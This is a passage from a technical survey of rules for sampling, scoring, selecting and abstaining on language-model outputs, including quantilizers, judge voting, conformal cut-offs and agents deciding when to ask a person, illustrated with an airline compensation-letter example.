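Iyengar compared a single judgement with a majority vote of nine, drawing each judgement from one of eight language-model judges chosen at random. On MATH-500 problems, the majority accepted 2.6% more of the right answers but 5.2% more of the wrong ones, and final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers. With 64 candidate answers per question, voting raised final accuracy there by 4.8 points.

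How strict a judge should be depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt at a software repair, rejecting any patch that a judge rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there were no other patches to use. A strict cut-off became worthwhile at about four attempts.

Iyengar's planning program, SPLIT, makes these choices together, using a small set of labelled samples to estimate the error rates. In every setting, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight on tasks outside that set. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or the most judges, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

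### What a threshold rule guarantees

Accepting the first draft above the 90th percentile is the same as picking at random from the best-scoring tenth of everything the model would write. Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of selection in 2016 as a safer alternative to choosing the highest-scoring option, and called it a *quantilizer*.

If the rule accepts a fraction q of drafts, selection makes no draft more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, whichever drafts the scorer misjudges. For example, if one draft in 1,000 makes a ruinous promise and the scorer gives every such draft top marks, then with q = 0.1 at most 1% of letters will contain that promise. With best-of-19, which reaches the same average percentile of 0.95, 1.9% of letters would contain it. The guarantee still holds if the airline limits the number of drafts and sends the best one so far when it reaches the limit.

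Another common measure of how far selection departs from the generator is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is the average logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made the chosen draft. For the threshold rule, every accepted draft becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/q). For best-of-N, a draft at percentile u becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely. The average of log u for the chosen draft is −1/N, so the divergence is

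log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this gives 2.00 for best-of-19 and 2.30 for the threshold rule with q = 0.1. By this measure, the threshold rule departs further from the generator because it never picks a draft below the 90th percentile, while best-of-19 sometimes does. The 1/q limit is more useful for the airline if it is mainly worried about a rare, disastrous draft.

Neither figure shows which method produces better letters, because that depends on Q. In the airline's example, the best threshold gives a true quality of 0.735 and the best fixed N gives 0.680. But raising the threshold too far is as harmful as raising N, because a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only from the drafts the scorer overrates most.

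### Putting expected quality into the threshold

If the airline has an estimate of Q, it can replace each score with the true quality expected at that score. The threshold τ then solves

E[ max(Q(U) − τ, 0) ] = c

where U is the percentile of a new draft. The airline accepts a draft if its expected quality is at least τ. When Q rises all the way, this still means accepting every score above some level. When Q falls near the top, the airline should reject the highest scores as well as the low ones.

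The table applies this to the example in which Q peaks at the 90th percentile, with a cost of 0.005 per draft.

| Rule | Average drafts | True quality | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the percentiles and accept above 0.90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Best fixed N | 5 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Best single threshold, 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Accept only between 0.81 and 0.915 | 9.3 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Rejecting the highest scores gives the best result here, but it is risky unless the airline has graded many drafts in that range. If Q doesn't actually fall there, the rule throws away the best letters. A lower single threshold gets more than half of the improvement and depends much less on the exact shape of Q.

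The estimate can also mislead if the scorer is more reliable on some requests than on others. On GPQA, SPLIT overestimated the benefit of extra judges about twofold when it used the same error rates for every question. Pairing each question's difficulty with its judges' error rates fixed this. *Distributional Process Reward Models* describes a calibration method that adapts to each partial solution. It generates many continuations from each one, counts how many reach the right answer, and trains a model to predict the range of likely success rates. Without calibration, such scorers tend to be overconfident, so a system samples too little on hard problems and accepts a wrong answer.

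### Selecting more cautiously

Another approach keeps sampling but relies less on the highest scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a pessimistic rule of this kind. According to *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), a draft's chance of selection under this rule rises in proportion to its score, whereas in soft best-of-N it rises exponentially.

Choosing a draft at random, with probability proportional to its score, limits the damage from overrated drafts but can waste most of the sampling. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, using this method on a large pool gives the same average result as best-of-2. An airline that made 100 drafts would gain almost nothing from 98 of them.

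Hsu and colleagues therefore adjust the degree of caution for each prompt, selecting more cautiously when many responses score near the maximum and more boldly when high scores are rare. Their method needs no labels, and it outperformed fixed rules in their tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, the distribution of scores alone can't show whether the top-scoring drafts are good. Gui and colleagues' test of score spread is a reason for doubt, although they didn't have the data to test Hsu and colleagues' method itself.

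When several outputs can give the same answer, the votes provide a second source of evidence. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) first discards answers that appear rarely, then chooses the highest-scoring answer among the rest. In the earlier compensation vote, the wrong amount, $400, beats the correct $600 by 45 votes to 40. Suppose the other 15 answers appear once each, and a scorer gives 0.70 to $400, 0.90 to $600 and 0.95 to a stray answer of $6,000. Best-of-100 then returns $6,000. If the airline first discards answers with less than 10% of the votes, the highest-scoring answer left is $600.

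Di and colleagues prove that extra draws don't make this method worse, provided that the scorer is accurate enough on average and gives the right answer a score close to its true value. Best-of-N can get worse, because more draws give rare, overrated answers more chances to appear. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the combined method beat both voting and best-of-N. It still fails if the right answer is too rare to pass the first step, or if the scorer rates a common wrong answer above the right one. It also doesn't work for whole letters, since no two drafts are the same, but the airline could use it to decide the amount before drafting the letter.

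## When to return nothing

The fallback value, v₀, works like the score of a draft that already exists. For the compensation letter, v₀ is 0.40, the value of passing the letter to staff.

If the airline knows how scores are distributed, has a correct scorer and can make as many drafts as it likes, a search is worth τ, which is 0.80 for this letter. The airline should therefore start a search only if τ is above v₀. If staff were quick and accurate enough to make handing over worth 0.85, the airline should not draft at all.

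The fallback affects only the airline's decision to start searching. Once the search has begun, the airline should never give up, because even after fifty poor drafts, the next one costs the same and has the same odds as the first. Continuing is still worth 0.80, and handing over is still worth 0.40.

Giving up later makes sense only if one of those assumptions fails. The airline may reach its limit on drafts with nothing worth sending. It may learn from failures that the letter is harder than it thought. Or the scorer may make mistakes, so a draft with a passing score could still be worse than handing the letter over.

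### Stopping and sending are separate decisions

With a limit of eight drafts, a score of 0.80 still ends the search, but the lowest score worth sending is 0.40. After a draft scores 0.65, the search continues, and that draft is worth sending if it is still the best after all eight.

Using the same threshold to stop sampling and to decide whether to send the best draft lowers the average result. An airline that treated 0.80 as the minimum for sending would hand about one letter in six to staff, which is worth 0.40, although the best drafts for those letters average 0.71. This would lose about 0.05 per letter overall. An airline that stopped at the first draft above 0.40 would net 0.67 per letter instead of 0.785.

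Percentiles are enough for deciding when to stop sampling, but they don't show whether a draft is better than what staff would write. Deciding whether to send a draft therefore requires a score with an absolute meaning.

### Giving up on a task that may be impossible

Suppose a reliable test suite checks programs, and the airline has no idea how often the model passes on a new task. It starts with every pass rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n failures and no pass, the next draft passes with probability 1/(n + 2). A pass is worth 1 − v₀ more than the fallback, so another draft is worthwhile as long as

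(1 − v₀) / (n + 2) > c

The airline should therefore give up after (1 − v₀)/c − 2 failures. At a cost of 0.05 per draft, that is 18 failures if the fallback is worthless and 8 if it is worth 0.5. With the fallback worth 0.5, the airline gets a pass on 89% of tasks, makes 2.7 drafts per task on average and nets an average of 0.81.

The rule is based only on the next draft, which is enough because a pass ends the search and a failure makes the following draft less promising. If one more draft isn't worth generating, a plan to generate several isn't worthwhile either.

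When to give up depends heavily on the starting beliefs about the pass rate. Treating all pass rates as equally likely implies an average of 50%, which is optimistic for hard tasks. A Beta(a, b) distribution is more flexible and works like an earlier record of a passes and b failures. After n more failures, the next draft passes with probability a/(a + b + n), and the airline should give up after a(1 − v₀)/c − a − b failures. In every row of this table, the average pass rate is 10%, each draft costs 0.05 and the fallback is worth nothing.

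| What the airline believes about pass rates | Give up after |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10% on every task | Never |
| They vary moderately, Beta(1, 9) | 10 failures |
| Close to zero on most tasks and high on a few, Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 2 failures |

To set a give-up point, the airline therefore needs to know both the average pass rate and how much the rate varies between tasks. It can estimate that variation from repeated attempts at past tasks.

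### How sure to be before answering

Without a reliable checker, the airline has to decide whether to send an answer that may be wrong. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses L and abstaining gives 0. If the answer is right with probability p, sending it is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is at least zero when

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, credits the theory behind this kind of rule to Chow (1970). If a correct compensation amount saves the airline $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $45, L is 9 and the airline should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

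Chow's rule is equivalent to comparing the answer with the fallback, but in different units. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the airline should answer when p is at least v₀, which corresponds to L = v₀/(1 − v₀). The rule applies to the current answer, so if that answer falls short, another draw may still be worthwhile before the airline abstains.

A model can't apply the rule if nobody tells it how harmful errors are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and that mistakes carry a penalty of t/(1 − t). A 90% target gives a penalty of 9, as in the airline's case. Getting models to follow such targets has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt in which the model failed to learn different behaviour for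 different targets, and offers a new training method meant to fix this.

Penalising wrong answers during training can also make a model finish fewer answers. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a limit on output length. Adding a penalty of 1 for wrong answers reduced the share of test problems it got wrong from 18.9% to 10.2%, but also reduced the share it got right from 41.4% to 29.4%. More attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer, which carries no penalty. This training favours not finishing on any problem where fewer than half of the submitted answers are right, and one half is Chow's threshold for L = 1. Chen and Li therefore reward only correct answers in training and decide afterwards which answers to withhold.

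Abstaining before an answer is complete also saves computation. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a small network to estimate, from the model's internal activity, the chance that an unfinished answer will be right. They abandon the answer when that chance falls below the value of the fallback. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When it abstained on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

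This rule can quit too early because it ignores the option of quitting later. Suppose the next paragraph will reveal whether the chance of success is 0.90 or 0, with equal odds. The current chance is 0.45, so the rule quits if the fallback is worth 0.50. Writing the paragraph and then deciding would be worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70, minus the penalty for generating it. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting. They prove that the rule does at least as well as deciding at a fixed later point, but only if unpromising answers can't recover before that point.

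### Training a scorer to reject everything

An ordinary reward model can't compare a draft with the fallback, because it learns only which of two answers people prefer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option to the training data, so that people can reject all the answers they see. The outside option gets a score of 0, and the chance that people choose answer i out of J answers is

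e^(Vᵢ) / (1 + e^(V₁) + … + e^(V_J))

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything, which gives a score of 0 the same meaning for every prompt. If there is only one answer, people are equally likely to accept or reject it at a score of 0, and 73% would accept it at a score of 1.

That meaning depends on keeping the true share of rejections in the training data. Suppose people reject every answer in 10% of cases, and someone rebalances the data to make that share half. Every score then falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, and many acceptable answers look unacceptable. The zero also reflects the labellers' standards, which may differ from the airline's v₀. For example, customers who label the data might accept a letter that staff could easily improve.

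Drawing more answers makes a mistaken approval more likely. Suppose every draft for a letter is unacceptable, but the scorer wrongly rates 5% of them above zero. A single draft then passes 5% of the time, and the best of 32 passes 81%. In Rho and Lee's experiment, false acceptances rose from 104 with one draw to 210 with 32, even though average quality improved.

Their guardrail raises the cut-off as the number of drafts grows, so that the best of N drafts on a hard prompt is no more likely to pass than a single draft was at the original cut-off. In the letter example, the cut-off for 32 drafts would let through only 0.16% of individual drafts. The guardrail generates 16 drafts and checks the best one. If that draft fails, it generates 16 more, and it returns nothing if the best of all 32 still falls short. In the experiment, the cut-offs were 0.60 after 16 drafts and 0.75 after 32, so a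 best score of 0.70 would pass the first check but not the second.

The guardrail cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. But it also cut correct acceptances from 1,539 to 1,053, and the share of acceptable responses it approved fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. Losing 486 good responses to avoid 147 bad ones is worthwhile only if a bad response does at least 3.3 times as much harm as a good one does good, both compared with the fallback.

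The test was also very different from customer service work. A model with only 270 million parameters wrote continuations of film reviews, and "acceptable" meant positive in tone. A sentiment classifier with added random noise labelled the continuations instead of people. Real people's reasons for rejecting a letter are more varied and probably harder for a scorer to learn.

### Cut-offs with a guaranteed error rate

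Some organisations would rather set a maximum error rate than assign a penalty to each error. *Conformal* methods use labelled examples to choose a cut-off that meets such a limit, whatever the distribution of scores. They require the labelled examples and new requests to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Chen and Li apply this to a single answer per problem. They measure the model's uncertainty by how improbable it found the words it wrote, averaging over the most surprising tenth of them. With 300 labelled problems and a limit of 6.5%, the procedure is as follows:

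1. Let the model answer each problem once, and keep only the wrong answers.
2. Sort them from most to least confident, and set the cut-off at the 19th.
3. Send a new answer only if the model is more confident than that.

A new wrong answer is accepted only if it ranks among the 19 most confident wrong answers in the combined set of 301 problems. The new problem is equally likely to be any of the 301, so the probability of this is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

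On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the procedure reduced wrong answers from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%, and right answers from 29.3% to 16.7%. The procedure is worth using on these problems if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of *all* problems, including those the system declined. Among the answers the system sent, about a quarter were wrong. Limiting the error rate among sent answers is harder. Chen and Li calculate that certifying a 10% limit with 90% confidence, when choosing among ten cut-offs, takes at least 44 accepted examples with no errors.

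Kotte gives a simple test of whether such a limit is realistic. If a share μ of the model's answers is wrong and the airline wants at most a share α of the sent ones to be wrong, it must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all answers. This is what a perfect scorer would withhold, since it would remove only wrong answers. For μ = 24% and α = 10% the minimum is 15.6%, and real scorers need to withhold more. If 80% of answers are wrong, the minimum is 78%, and the airline would do better to look for another model.

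The guarantee can also fail when the requests change. Kotte calibrated cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target, and the results exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Chen and Li saw the same problem with a smaller model, when a cut-off from easier problems accepted every complete answer on Omni-MATH and wrong answers reached 9.8% to 12.8% instead of 6.5%. An airline that calibrates on baggage enquiries should therefore recalibrate before using the cut-off for legal complaints.

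### Returning a set of drafts

The same idea can govern how many drafts to make. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that returns a set of drafts likely to contain at least one that is acceptable. The method rejects a draft if its estimated quality is below a cut-off or if it is too similar to a draft already in the set. It stops drawing when its confidence in the whole set reaches a separate cut-off, or after 20 draws. The airline could give such a set to an employee, who would pick the best letter. A customer couldn't use it, because the guarantee doesn't identify which draft is acceptable.

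They choose the cut-offs with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) contrasts it with conformal risk control, the method Chen and Li use, which limits the expected error rate. Learn-then-Test keeps the error rate itself below the limit, with a stated confidence over random draws of the calibration sample. Suppose the airline wants at most 10% of sets to lack an acceptable draft, with 95% confidence, and has 300 labelled letters. A single combination of cut-offs qualifies if it fails on 21 letters or fewer, because a combination with a true failure rate above 10% would do that well less than 5% of the time. Testing many combinations requires a correction, since one of them might qualify by luck.

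If no combination qualifies, the method returns nothing for *any* letter at that target. This happens when the limit on draws is too low for the model. For example, if 12% of letters have no acceptable draft among the first 20, no cut-off can bring failures down to 10%.

The guarantee assumes that calibration letters and new letters come independently from the same distribution, which excludes conversations where each message depends on the last. It also holds only on average across letters, so a 10% failure rate could consist of 2% on baggage enquiries and 40% on disputed claims. Letters count as "acceptable" if they pass the labelling check, so the guarantee remains valid if that check is too strict but not if it is too lenient.

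In experiments on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. For trivia, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities produced sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted draws.

Later methods deal with requests that the model may not be able to answer. *SAFER* (2025) finds the smallest number of draws that meets the error limit on calibration data, and abstains if even the maximum number doesn't. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a label for "everything else" to the set when the right answer may not have appeared yet. A set with this label rules out very little, so returning it is close to abstaining.

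Noorani and colleagues use the number of times each answer has appeared to decide when to stop. Suppose ten draws give $600 five times, $400 twice and three other amounts once each. The share of draws whose answer appeared exactly once, 30%, estimates the chance that the next answer will be new. One more draw is expected to lower that chance by about 2 × (number of answers seen exactly twice) / (number of draws)², or 0.02. Sampling stops when this expected fall is below a cut-off that keeps the average number of draws within budget. The estimated fall is zero until some answer has appeared exactly twice, so the airline should require a few draws first.

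On the GSM8K problems, they aimed to cover the right answer 95% of the time, and their sets needed the "everything else" label on 16% of problems. They also extended the method of Quach and colleagues to allow the label, and that method needed it on 70% of problems with the same average number of draws. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution the model samples from instead of a rule for when to stop.

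### Asking a person

Handing over a letter has a fallback value (v₀) of 0.40 only if someone has time to deal with it. When staff are busy, v₀ falls and the airline should keep trying for longer. If all pass rates are equally likely and each attempt has a cost of 0.05, lowering v₀ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the number of failures before giving up from 8 to 12.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that can all ask the same person for help. Each agent lacks a fact that may be in the records. It can search for the fact, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

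Suppose the fact is in the records with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

An agent that has asked and has no other work should keep searching while the person is away, as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's answer, w the cost of each period of delay and a the chance that the person is available in a given period. A successful search avoids the cost of the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. For example, with p = 0.6, α = 0.5, a = 0.5, c = 0.1 and η = w = 1, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

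When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. In the same example, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner, because the answer may arrive while it is working. In another example, one extra unit of work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. An agent that rarely asks isn't necessarily making good use of staff time.

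The order in which the person should answer questions depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose the penalty for delay is 4 per period for task A and 1 for task B, and a search would find the fact for A 75% of the time and for B 10% of the time. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

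Wang and colleagues approximate the best policy by calculating how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. If neither agent has other work or a useful search left, the penalty for this delay is min(w₁, w₂)/a. For example, if the tasks have delay penalties w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1 and the person is available half of the time (a = 0.5), it is 2. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the approximate policy's total penalty was on average 0.07% higher than the lowest possible. The total was 31% higher when always asking about the most urgent task without searching, and 43% higher when searching once before asking.

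They also tried the policy on simulated purchasing tasks carried out by GPT-6.1 Sol. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11% less on average than one that ignored competition for the person's time. That figure comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies cost the same.

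The model assumes that the person's answers and successful searches are always correct, and that the agents know the probabilities. Underestimating how often the person was available raised costs by up to 10% in individual simulations. The agents also never act on a guess, so the model leaves out the tradeoff between the harm of a wrong answer and the delay of waiting for a right one.
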